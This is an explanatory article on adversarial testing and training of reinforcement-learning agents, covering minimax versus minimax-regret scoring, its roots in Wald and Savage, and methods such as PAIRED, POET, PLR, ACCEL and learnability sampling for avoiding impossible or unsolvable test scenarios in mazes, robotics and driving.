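# Impossible Test Scenarios and Regret-Based Adversaries in Safety Testing

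## Adversaries, impossible scenarios and regret

Adversarial testing uses an opponent, or adversary, to look for situations in which an automated system fails. The adversary can be a person, a program or another trained model, and the system can be a robot controller, a self-driving car, a game-playing agent or a language model. Engineers also use adversaries in training, where the system practices on the situations they find. In both cases, the adversary needs a score. Giving it a point for every failure, the obvious choice, rewards it for setting impossible tasks, because those are the surest way to make a system fail. Regret-based methods instead score the adversary by the gap between what the system achieved and what was achievable.

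Developers turn to adversaries because they cannot write down every situation that matters. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developer knows that the objects can lie in many positions, some of them stacked, but not which arrangements the warehouse will produce. One easy answer is domain randomization, drawing situations at random from a fixed distribution, but random draws rarely have much structure. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, show an agent that had practised on many grids of randomly scattered blocks but could not find the goal in a simple layout of four rooms. The random process could have produced those walls but was very unlikely to, so the agent never learned to walk around one. An adversary keeps adjusting the blocks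 in response to the agent's mistakes, so it does not depend on luck to produce such layouts.

Suppose the adversary's reward is minus the agent's score. The adversary could search for a layout that exposes a weakness, such as a long corridor that the agent gives up on, or it could surround the goal with blocks. Surrounding the goal defeats every agent and keeps working as the agent improves, so the adversary's training tends to lead there. Dennis and colleagues trained such an adversary and got mazes with unreachable goals. The same thing can happen in a driving simulator. A program that controls the surrounding traffic and earns a point per collision can cut in front of the tested car at a distance too short for any brakes. Even the best possible car would crash, so a tester who reads the logged crash as evidence of a flaw will search for a nonexistent fault.

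### Policy, scenario, return and regret

A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which a system chooses its actions from what it has observed so far. A *scenario*, written θ, is one fully specified test situation: where every block stands, how every other car moves. (Papers also say level, environment or parameter setting.) A policy that runs in a scenario collects a reward r at each time step t, and its *return* is the total,

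U(π, θ) = Σ γᵗ rₜ

where the discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, can make later rewards count for less. Where chance plays a part, U stands for the average return over many runs.

A *failure-maximizing adversary* picks the scenario that makes U(π, θ) as small as possible. The matching rule for choosing a policy is to take the one whose worst return is highest:

maximin: choose π to maximize min over θ of U(π, θ)

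Authors who count losses instead of returns call this rule minimax, which is why the term "minimax training" is common in the machine-learning literature.

Regret needs one more quantity, the best return that any policy could get in the scenario. Write it U\*(θ). Then

R(π, θ) = U\*(θ) − U(π, θ)

minimax regret: choose π to minimize max over θ of R(π, θ)

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the policy did as well as any policy could have. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use the same definitions for agents that must work with unfamiliar partners. They recommend the worst-case rule when a result below some threshold is intolerable, as with casualties in surgery, and regret when the aim is to avoid doing far worse than was possible.

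Whether a scenario is possible depends on a *pass criterion*, which in the simplest case is a minimum return c. A scenario is *solvable* if U\*(θ) ≥ c, so that at least one policy could pass, and *impossible* if U\*(θ) < c. Papers on control call these scenarios feasible and infeasible. Choosing the threshold can be delicate. The tested policy and its score play no part in the definition. The set of policies that count as available does matter, since a robot with stronger motors or a wider field of view can pass tests that the actual robot cannot.

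In an impossible scenario, every policy's return is below c, so regret cannot exceed the difference between c and the worst possible return. That regret is zero if all failures score the same, but a little remains if some failures score better than others.

### Two policies and two scenarios

Dennis and colleagues give a small example in an appendix in which the two rules disagree. In this example, a return between 75 and 100 counts as success, and a return between −1 and 0 counts as failure. The first two columns of figures are the returns, and the rest are calculated from them.

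| Policy | Return in θ₁ | Return in θ₂ | Worst return | Regret in θ₁ | Regret in θ₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Scenario θ₂ is impossible because the best return in it is 0, which is a failure. Policy B passes the only passable scenario, but the worst-case rule picks A because A's worst return is 0 and B's is −1. Under this rule, a one-point difference in a scenario where both policies fail outweighs a 100-point difference in the passable one. Minimax regret picks B, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A. Randomizing between the policies barely changes the result, since the best mixture uses B 100 times in 101 and reduces the largest regret to just under 1.

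In the table, a failure-maximizing adversary has no reason to prefer either scenario against A, since A gets 0 in both. A regret-based adversary chooses θ₁, where A has a real flaw. Against B, both adversaries choose θ₂, the regret-based one because a regret of 1 is still higher than a regret of 0. So a regret-based adversary can produce impossible scenarios once the policy has no larger flaw. The tester can guard against this by checking the size of the score, which is 1 here rather than 100.

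Averaging over scenarios, which is what domain randomization amounts to, gets this table right: B averages 49.5 and A averages 0. Dennis and colleagues therefore add a second example, with five scenarios and six policies. One policy returns 75 everywhere and so always passes. Each of the other five returns 100 in four scenarios and 0 in the fifth, for an average of 80. Averaging picks one of those five, and with it a failure that was avoidable. The largest regret of the steady policy is 25, against 100 for each of the others, so minimax regret picks the steady one. (The worst-case rule does too.)

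The theorem behind the examples shows that minimax regret always selects a policy that passes every solvable scenario, provided three conditions hold. Successes and failures must form two separate bands of return, the gap between the bands must be wider than either band, and there must be a single policy that passes every solvable scenario.

To prove this, let C be the gap. In a solvable scenario the all-passing policy succeeds, so it trails the best return by at most the width of the success band, which is less than C. In an impossible scenario every policy fails, so the all-passing policy trails by at most the width of the failure band, which is also less than C. Its largest regret is therefore below C. Any policy that fails a solvable scenario has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret. In the first table, C is 75, the success band is 25 wide and the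 failure band is 1 wide.

The condition that is hard to meet is that a single policy passes every scenario that can be passed. This condition fails when a policy cannot tell from its observations which scenario it is in, and minimax regret then has problems of its own.

### Wald, Savage and Milnor

These rules predate machine learning. They come from statistics, where they were developed for choosing how to act when the state of the world is unknown and no one can assign probabilities to the possible states. The statistician Abraham Wald first proposed minimizing the largest expected loss in 1939. His paper *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) re-derived the main results from weaker assumptions, and a book of the same title followed in 1950. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011) traces how Wald came to see the problem as a two-person zero-sum game against Nature. Wald granted that Nature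 can hardly be said to wish anyone harm, and defended acting as if it did only as "perhaps not unreasonable". In adversarial testing, someone has actually built a hostile opponent.

Leonard Savage, a younger statistician who had worked in the same wartime research group, reviewed the book in 1951. According to Giocoli, Savage complained that Wald had confused how little a decision earns with how much less it earns than the best decision in the same state. The two are the same only if the best attainable income is zero in every state. Otherwise, minimizing the largest negative income is a rule for "ultra-pessimistic" people.

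*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) defines loss as the best attainable income minus the actual income. This is the regret formula above in different notation. Savage disliked the word "regret" because it seemed too emotional and suggested that people always find out afterwards what they missed.

One of the book's examples is directly relevant to impossible tests. There are three coins, either one penny and two dimes or two pennies and one dime, and a player must guess whether the odd one out is a penny or a dime. If it is a penny, the player pays a tax of 10; if it is a dime, the player receives a bonus of 20. Looking at one coin costs 1, and a wrong guess costs 8. Savage notes that the tax and the bonus don't affect the loss, since nothing the player does can change them, so only the fee for looking and the penalty for a wrong guess count. The rule then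 recommends looking at one coin chosen at random and guessing that the odd coin is the other kind, as any statistician would. That guess is wrong one time in three, so the expected loss is 1 + 8/3, or 3⅔.

Applying the worst-case rule to raw income instead gives bad advice. The worst states are the ones with the tax, where no one can do better than −10. The only way to be sure of −10 is to skip the inspection and guess "penny" every time. If the odd coin is a dime, the guess is wrong, but the bonus still leaves the player with 12, so the rule is satisfied. The player gives up a cheap, useful observation because of an unavoidable tax. An unreachable goal distorts a test in the same way, since it lowers everyone's score by an amount unrelated to skill and then dominates the comparison. Savage preferred regret, but *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) cites a 1992 reply that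 minimax regret can also lead people to ignore information.

John Milnor gave axioms for the competing rules. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) began as a memorandum for the RAND Corporation and became a book chapter in 1954. Its derivation of minimax regret uses an axiom called column linearity, which says that adding the same amount to every payoff in one state should leave the ranking of the options unchanged. Puppe and Schlag (2006), who restate Milnor's axioms in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, find little intuitive appeal in column linearity and use a different axiom. Its appeal is fairly plain for someone comparing test results, because a scenario that is equally harsh on every option just subtracts a constant from every payoff in that state.

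Minimax regret fails one of the axioms on the same list. Adding a new option can change the order of the old ones if the new option is the sole best in some state, which never happens under the worst-case rule. If a policy C that returns 80 in θ₁ and 100 in θ₂ is added to the first table, the rule rightly chooses C, whose largest regret is 20. But A now ranks above B, although their returns are the same as before. The best return in θ₂ has risen from 0 to 100, so B's regret there is 101, while A's largest regret is still 100. The order changed because θ₂ turned out to be solvable, so a regret score is only as reliable as the tester's knowledge of which states are solvable.

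Dennis and colleagues applied this theory to machine learning in what they called unsupervised environment design, which automatically generates training scenarios from an environment whose details the developer leaves unspecified. They matched domain randomization to Laplace's principle of treating all unknown cases as equally likely, the failure-maximizing adversary to Wald's rule, and the regret-based adversary to Savage's rule.

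### Impossible, unrealistic or wrongly marked

A failure found by an adversary can mislead in three ways, and regret helps with only one of them. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard and at once. If a pedestrian steps out five metres ahead and there are walls on both sides, the scenario is *impossible* because no policy can avoid the collision. Regret helps here because it is near zero for any car that brakes promptly and, if the return takes account of impact speed, higher for a car that never brakes.

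A scenario can also be possible but unrealistic. Suppose a lorry reverses across four lanes at motorway speed, leaving a gap that a car could get through only by swerving at exactly the right instant. A car that misses the gap has high regret because it could have avoided the crash. Whether an engineer should spend a month on this failure depends on how often lorries do this, but the regret formula does not include probability. Savage recognised this problem and illustrated it with an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. A follower of the minimax rule would toss a coin, although any sensible person in 1954 would have bet against it.

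The third fault is a *wrong pass criterion*. Suppose a cyclist has fallen in the road and the car steers safely round, but the test fails the car because a wheel crossed the centre line. Regret is then wrong too, because both of the scores it compares are based on that criterion. A bad criterion can also make an easy scenario look impossible. If the test requires the car to keep moving, stay in its lane and miss the cyclist, no policy can pass. Testers should rewrite a wrong criterion, whereas they should remove an impossible scenario and give an unrealistic one less weight.

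Before a failure counts against a system, then, someone has to show that a pass was possible. One recorded pass by any policy working under the same limits is enough. Showing that a scenario is impossible takes an argument, such as a search of the maze that finds no open path or the braking distance calculation, because even a thousand failures don't prove it.

Such arguments often can't be made in complicated environments. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) instead treats a level as unsolvable, and scores it zero, if no attempt has ever solved it. This keeps the adversary from favoring unsolvable levels. But it also gives zero to solvable levels that no agent has solved so far, and some of the flaws most worth finding may be in those levels.

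The other common substitute is a *reference policy*, which is a second agent, a planner, a driver model or a person whose result stands in for the best achievable return. A reference policy can never beat U\*(θ), so the regret computed from it is at most the true regret. If the reference passes and the tested policy fails, the flaw is real. If both fail, the computed regret is close to zero, which could mean either that the scenario is impossible or that the reference is weak.

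## Mazes with unreachable goals

The best-known remedy for impossible scenarios is PAIRED, a training method that Dennis and colleagues published in 2020 and tested mainly on maze navigation. PAIRED trains a second agent as the reference policy and rewards the adversary for mazes that the second agent solves and the first does not. Researchers had already tried to prevent impossible tasks in simpler ways, by limiting the adversary's strength, discarding scenarios with very low scores, or making the adversary perform each task before setting it.

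### Earlier remedies

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk, hop and swim while an adversary pushed them. Both sides used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward, and the adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's. The pushes represented differences between the simulator and the real world, such as in friction. For a two-legged walker, the best controller trained this way scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best one trained without an adversary. A running robot gained slightly less, and the hopper and the swimmer gained nothing, but the training also helped robots cope with changes in mass and friction.

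This reward does not discourage impossible tasks. The only safeguard is a cap on the adversary's force, and Pinto and colleagues admit that an unreasonably strong adversary can always keep the robot from succeeding. Someone therefore has to choose the cap without knowing what the robot could withstand, and a force that suits a trained robot may overwhelm one that has just started training. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the robot, which leads to overly aggressive pushes and unstable training.

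*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) filters scenarios by score instead. POET builds obstacle courses of gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground for a two-legged walker, and trains a separate controller for each course. When a controller scores at least 200 on its course, POET randomly changes the course to produce new ones. It keeps a new course only if the controller scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

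The lower limit is deliberately well below 230. An earlier algorithm kept a maze only if some current agent could already solve it, so it deleted mazes that an agent could have learned to solve with a little more practice. POET's results show how easily a tester who saw only failed runs could mistake a solvable course for an impossible one. Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had solved and trained new controllers on them from scratch, five times each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers learned to stop in front of the obstacles to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling.

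Score limits suit the walker because it earns reward for every bit of forward progress, whereas a maze agent usually earns nothing until it reaches the goal. *Watts* (2022), which presents a software framework for this kind of research, reports a run of POET in mazes with limits of 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about one in 800 proposed mazes passed the filter, and nearly all the others were rejected as too hard. A score of zero could mean that the goal was walled in or that the agent just hadn't learned to find it.

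Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, had the adversary show that each task was possible by doing it. The adversary, "Alice", acts for a while and then hands over to the learner, "Bob". In one version the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the other, Bob has to undo what Alice did. If t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps they take, their rewards, apart from a scaling factor, are

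R_B = −t_B

R_A = max(0, t_B − t_A)

If Bob fails, t_B counts as the time limit minus t_A. With a limit of 80 steps, Alice earns 70 − 10 = 60 when Bob fails a task that took her 10 steps, but only 50 − 30 = 20 when he fails one that took her 30. Alice therefore does best by setting the simplest tasks that Bob cannot do.

Alice's demonstration is good evidence that the task is possible, but the method only works if the environment resets or actions are at least nearly reversible. Alice can also only set tasks inside an existing environment, such as moving a key or switching off a light, and cannot design a new maze.

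### How PAIRED works

PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, separates designing the task from demonstrating it. It trains three neural networks at once. The *protagonist* is the agent that the developer wants to train, the *antagonist* is a second agent with the same abilities, and the adversary builds the mazes. A round of training has five steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze on a grid with 169 free cells. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time.
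2. The protagonist makes several attempts at the maze. It sees only a 5-by-5 patch of cells and the direction it is facing. Reaching the goal at step M, out of at most T steps, earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and failing earns 0.
3. The antagonist makes several attempts at the same maze under the same rules.
4. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
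5. The adversary and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, the protagonist receives minus the estimate, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates all three.

If the goal is walled in, every attempt scores 0, and the adversary's reward is also 0. The adversary gets a positive reward only if the antagonist reaches the goal at least once, which shows that an agent with the protagonist's view and movements can solve the maze.

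Using the antagonist's best attempt instead of its average makes the regret estimate less noisy and rewards the adversary for mazes that are hard but solvable. It can also produce a gap between two equally good agents. If each solves a maze half the time, the antagonist's best return will usually be well above the protagonist's average. That gap reflects a real weakness, since the maze is solvable and the protagonist misses the goal half the time.

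In a variant of the last step, Dennis and colleagues let the two agents learn from the ordinary maze reward, and only the adversary learned from regret. The agents then learned to solve more complex mazes. Dennis and colleagues suspect that regret is a noisy reward for an agent, because it depends partly on how well the other agent does.

### Why the adversary starts with easy mazes

An adversary that looks for large regret starts with easy mazes rather than the hardest solvable ones. Jaques and Dennis explain why by imagining a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that fails everywhere. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.964 in a maze that takes 10 steps and 0.784 in one that takes 60. The protagonist earns 0 in both, so these numbers are also the regrets, and the adversary gets more for the short maze. Once the protagonist has learned the short maze, the regret there falls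 towards zero and the adversary has to find something harder. The protagonist therefore gets gradually harder mazes without anyone planning the sequence.

Whether a regret-based adversary behaves differently from a failure-maximizing one depends on the bonus for speed. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, work through a case without one. The learner receives +1 for success and −1 for failure, however long it takes, and the adversary cannot build impossible tasks. The best possible return is then 1 in every task, so regret is largest where the learner is least likely to succeed, and a regret-based adversary behaves exactly like a failure-maximizing one. For example, in a long chain of states with the reward at the far end, the chance of reaching it by random moves shrinks exponentially with the chain's length, so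 the adversary can increase regret just by making the chain longer.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 in Dennis and colleagues' paper was proved in the previous section. One of its conditions is that the gap between failing and passing returns is wider than the spread within either group.

The reward in the maze experiments doesn't meet this condition. Successful returns range from 0.1, for arriving at the last moment, to nearly 1, and failures score 0. The successes therefore span about 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1. A policy that fails the 60-step maze has a regret of 0.784, while one that reaches the goal of the 10-step maze only at step 250 has a regret of 0.864. The rule can therefore rank a policy that fails a solvable maze above one that is merely slow. Making the speed bonus less than half of the total reward would satisfy the condition, but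 it would also weaken the adversary's preference for easy mazes.

By Theorem 2, the protagonist's policy in the training game is a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. First, the three players are in a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that none of them could do better by changing only its own strategy. Second, the antagonist and the adversary could not do better by changing their strategies together.

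The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as a single player that picks both a maze and a way of walking through it. This player's reward is the regret and the protagonist's is minus the regret, so the game is zero-sum. By the minimax theorem, each player's equilibrium strategy in such a game gives it the best result it can guarantee against any opponent. For the protagonist, that is the smallest possible maximum regret.

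Without the condition about joint changes, an impossible maze can be an equilibrium. Suppose the adversary always walls in the goal and neither agent has learned to solve any maze. Neither agent can gain by changing its policy, since no policy solves the maze. The adversary can't gain by building a different maze, since both agents would score zero there too. Only a joint change, in which the adversary builds an easy maze and the antagonist solves it, would produce any regret.

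Without this condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, a guarantee that two useless agents satisfy. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the regret in an equilibrium is at most zero. No maze has higher regret, because the adversary would have switched to it.

Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that went through the grid cell by cell, deciding whether to put the agent, the goal, a block or nothing in each. Agents learned to solve mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 under the standard design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary's random choices produced mostly impossible mazes, so the agents learned nothing and the adversary had no regret to learn from. They recommend designing the adversary so that even random choices often produce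 solvable scenarios.

### Results in mazes and on a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a failure-maximizing, or "minimax", adversary, which built mazes in the same way as PAIRED's adversary but had no antagonist. They also tested a population of minimax adversaries and agents to approximate POET. The longest routes that agents could solve kept growing under PAIRED, but stayed shorter and at about the same length under all the other methods.

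They then tested the agents in mazes designed by people, which none of the agents had seen in training. All the methods did well in the easy ones. In a maze named Labyrinth, the PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for minimax training and 0% for domain randomization. In another, named Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five trained agents. The differences are large enough to show that PAIRED helped. But the PAIRED agents still failed most trials in both mazes, even though all the mazes were solvable, so they were far from the all-passing policy of Theorem 1.

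In the second experiment, an adversary applied extra twisting forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The robot first practiced for 100 rounds without interference. Over the next 300 rounds, the adversary's strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own, and training then continued at full strength. The minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed. The PAIRED adversary also lowered the reward but left the robot able to hop, because the adversary was rewarded only if a second robot could still do well under the same forces. When Dennis and colleagues later varied the robot's mass and the friction, the robot trained with PAIRED did better than the one trained with minimax.

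The paper describes the full-strength minimax adversary as able to make the task unsolvable. A reward of zero doesn't prove this, since the robot might have failed to learn a response that existed. But it does show that training had stopped being useful, and that the minimax method had depended on limiting the adversary's strength.

### When the antagonist fails too

PAIRED gives the same score to an impossible maze as to one the antagonist cannot solve yet, so it avoids impossible mazes only by avoiding every maze that is too hard for the antagonist. Early in training, when neither agent can do much, this may rule out almost every maze. The adversary then gets no signal that an easier maze would score higher, and Gur and colleagues point out that the adversary does no better than choosing at random. If the antagonist later stops improving, the mazes stop getting harder, and nothing trains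 the protagonist to become better than the antagonist.

Gur and colleagues saw this in grid worlds where an agent had to complete tasks such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and putting a ball in a box. Often no agent earned any reward, and training stalled. Their replacement, CoDE, adds a reward for the adversary based on the number of elements it puts into a task. With a larger task, the adversary earns more if the best agent succeeds and loses more if that agent does badly, which encourages it to simplify tasks when all the agents are failing. Agents trained with CoDE solved 45% of the grid tasks, compared with 16% for PAIRED. On five kinds of simulated website, including login forms and flight bookings, they solved between 92% and 98% of the tasks, while PAIRED agents solved between 6% and 20%.

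CoDE had an advantage over a maze builder because its generator could only assemble possible tasks. When every agent failed a task, it was always because the task was too hard for them at that stage. The number of elements in a task was also a reasonable measure of its difficulty. In a maze, an extra block may make no difference or may cut off the goal, and counting blocks won't show which.

CoDE also drops the fixed antagonist. It estimates regret as the best score in a group of agents minus the group's average, so any agent can serve as the reference. Gur and colleagues found that this worked better than PAIRED's estimate on the websites, where PAIRED's training stalled on the harder tasks. Dennis and colleagues had tried similar estimates in their mazes and found them worse than a fixed antagonist. They thought this might be because an adversary cannot coordinate with an antagonist that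 keeps changing, and Theorem 2 assumes such coordination. The better version seems to depend on the task.

### Unstable training and the 2023 repairs

A stronger antagonist would not solve every problem. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) tested PAIRED on a car-racing game where the adversary designs the track. The adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, the protagonist learned bad habits on them, and the tracks became simpler over time. In mazes, they also tested a method that estimates regret without an antagonist and uses the estimates to choose among random layouts. Agents trained this way for fewer than 250 million steps beat PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion. *PACE* (2026) calls PAIRED the first principled approach to generating environments automatically, but describes this alternative as a response to the inefficiency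 of training an antagonist. Jiang and colleagues also stress that the theorems apply only at an equilibrium and do not guarantee that training will reach one.

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, traced the problem to two causes. First, the adversary stopped exploring too early. It gets a single reward after placing dozens of objects, and the two agents that determine this reward are changing too. In mazes, it often settled on a narrow range of nearly empty layouts. Second, the protagonist could fall behind and never catch up. After 5 million steps of car racing, it still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist found easy. These tracks were possible and the regret on them was real, so the adversary was doing what it was rewarded for. But the expectation that a learner will eventually master the easiest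 task it fails did not hold.

They tried a separate fix for each cause. An *entropy bonus* rewards the adversary and both agents for varying their choices. *Behavioural cloning* trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, which has already learned to drive the track, and in a two-way version the antagonist also imitates the protagonist. The table gives the average return on 20 copies of Formula One circuits and the average success rate in 12 test mazes. The maze agents had trained on mazes with either 25 blocks or between 0 and 60. The last row shows methods that reuse good random scenarios and have no learned adversary.

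| Training method | Car racing (return) | Mazes, 25 blocks | Mazes, 0–60 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With one-way imitation | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way imitation | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With bonus and two-way imitation | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| No learned adversary | 531 | 64% | 61% |

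The entropy bonus is the only repair that helped on its own in all three settings. Imitation was less predictable. The version with the bonus and two-way imitation had the best racing result and was the only one of the five repaired versions to beat the method without a learned adversary there. None of the five beat that method in the mazes, and two-way imitation alone made PAIRED worse in the mazes with 0 to 60 blocks. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that in the 25-block mazes the two agents were about equally good, so the antagonist had little to gain from copying the protagonist. Neither repair deals directly with mazes that both agents fail, because there is then no successful run to imitate and the regret is still zero.

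In a smaller experiment, Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned adversary with a program that randomly edits stored mazes and keeps those with high regret between the two agents. Combined with one-way imitation, this solved 79% of the test mazes, compared with 75% for ACCEL, a leading method that edits mazes in the same way but estimates regret from a single agent. The four-point lead is not strong evidence, because ACCEL had scored 61% on the same mazes in the earlier comparison. Still, this variant is the most successful form of PAIRED in these mazes, even without a trained adversary. It keeps PAIRED's antagonist, whose successful runs show which mazes are possible.

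## Robot navigation and faulty regret estimates

Exact regret depends on the best return that any policy could get, which a program can compute only in simple environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for example, solves each of its generated levels with a graph algorithm. This is rarely practical for a robot navigating a cluttered room with a laser scanner. PAIRED substitutes its antagonist's score for the best possible return, but most later methods have no antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own record. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the two most common estimates on a simulated robot and found that the estimates mostly selected maps the robot could already cross.

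### Replaying and editing levels

*Prioritized level replay*, or PLR, generates levels at random instead of training an adversary to build mazes. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret in a buffer. In each round, the agent either tries a new random level, which enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough, or replays a stored one. PLR is more likely to replay stored levels that have high estimated regret or that the agent has not visited for a while.

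In the original version, the agent learns from both kinds of round. Robust PLR, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the random levels only for scoring and trains the agent only on replayed ones. Their reasoning is that random levels pull the policy towards doing well in unstructured layouts at the expense of its worst case. Suppose a fraction q of the training levels maximize regret and the rest are random. At equilibrium, the policy's largest regret is then within

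2(1 − q)(B⁺ − B⁻)

of the smallest possible value, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half the levels are random, this comes to 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. Training only on replayed levels makes q equal to 1 and the gap zero. In the car-racing game, the robust version beat the original on 20 Formula One circuits after training on half as much data.

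*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which edits stored levels by making small random changes, such as adding or removing a block, so complicated levels can build up from simple ones. ACCEL trains a single agent on one desktop graphics processor, whereas POET needs a population of agents. At equilibrium, ACCEL has the same minimax regret guarantee as robust PLR, but for both methods the guarantee depends on the scores being true regrets.

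### Two estimates from one agent

Both of the common estimates use the agent's *value function*, V(s), which predicts how much reward the agent will still collect from state s. The first, *positive value loss* (PVL), is

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0)

where Aₜ = Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, summed from step t to the end of the run, and δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

Here T is the length of the run, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later steps count. The term δₖ is positive when a step turns out better than the agent predicted, so PVL averages the pleasant surprises and ignores the disappointments. The second estimate, *maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC), is

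MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever had in that level. The agent's own best run serves as the reference policy.

If only reaching the goal earns reward, both estimates tend to be low in an impossible maze, where R_max is 0 and nothing goes better than expected. But both also depend on accurate predictions. Suppose success is worth 1, and a robot crosses 80% of all maps but cannot tell from its sensors which ones are hard, so it predicts 0.8 everywhere. MaxMC then gives a score of 0.2 to a map that the robot always crosses, 0.2 to one that it crosses half the time, and −0.8 to one that it has never crossed. The true regrets are 0, 0.5 and, if the last map is solvable, 1. MaxMC gives impossible maps a low score, but it gives the same score to solvable maps that the robot has never crossed, where regret is largest, and it scores mastered and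 half-mastered maps equally.

Jiang and colleagues warned that PVL is highly biased because it depends on the current policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) adds that errors in either estimate can give too much weight to tasks where the agent does badly only because of randomness.

### What the estimates picked out in JaxNav

Rutherford and colleagues tested the estimates in JaxNav, a simulator they wrote to be closer to real robotics than grid mazes. A robot half a metre wide drives across an 11-by-11-metre map with walls in up to 60% of the cells. It senses obstacles within 6 metres, its own speed and the direction of the goal. Reaching the goal earns 4 points and a collision loses 4. The robot also receives small rewards for getting closer to the goal and small penalties for taking time or driving near walls.

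The researchers ran the best robot trained with PLR and MaxMC on random maps and collected 2,500 maps spread evenly over ten bins of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the robot on these maps again and compared two regret estimates, MaxMC and PVL, with the success rates. Accurate estimates would be close to zero on maps that the robot always crossed, but MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate. PVL was somewhat higher on maps that the robot crossed only some of the time, but it varied so much that many maps the robot always crossed scored just as high.

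On their own, these weak correlations would show only that the estimates were noisy. The contents of the buffers are stronger evidence, because they show that the agents were spending most of their practice on levels they had already mastered. The median success rate on stored levels was 96% under PVL and 98% under MaxMC with PLR, and 95% and 100% with ACCEL. When four robots shared a map, neither PLR nor ACCEL did better than domain randomization. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees so little of the map cannot predict its return well.

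### Ranking maps by failure rate

These results could mean that regret is a poor guide for training or just that the estimates of it were poor. To find out which, Rutherford and colleagues ranked maps by 1 − p, where p is the robot's success rate, and sampled only maps with an open path to the goal. On such maps, 1 − p is close to the true regret, since a perfect robot would nearly always arrive. Regret worked as a guide when the researchers could measure it this way. Robots trained with it did as well as those trained with the best method in the paper, both on their worst maps and on a set of maps designed by people.

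The same ranking did badly once the random maps included impossible ones, because those ranked highest. Rutherford and colleagues report this without figures. In a pass-or-fail task, regret is p\* − p, where p\* is the success rate of the best possible policy. The failure rate, 1 − p, equals regret only when p\* is 1. If the goal is walled in, p\* is 0 and so is the regret, but 1 − p is 1, the highest possible score. Someone who ranks maps by failure rate without knowing which are solvable is therefore using a failure-maximizing adversary.

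Their method, *Sampling for Learnability* (SFL), does not need that knowledge. It ranks maps by *learnability*, p(1 − p), a formula from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. Here p is the chance that an attempt gives the robot a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. The table compares the scores, assuming that the best policy always passes any solvable map.

| Map | p | True regret | 1 − p | p(1 − p) |
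|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solvable, never yet crossed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crossed one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Crossed half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always crossed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability correctly gives impossible maps a score of zero, but it also gives zero to solvable maps that the robot has never crossed, where regret is largest. Measurement error causes it to miss even more solvable maps. A robot that crosses a map one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and the map will then look impossible.

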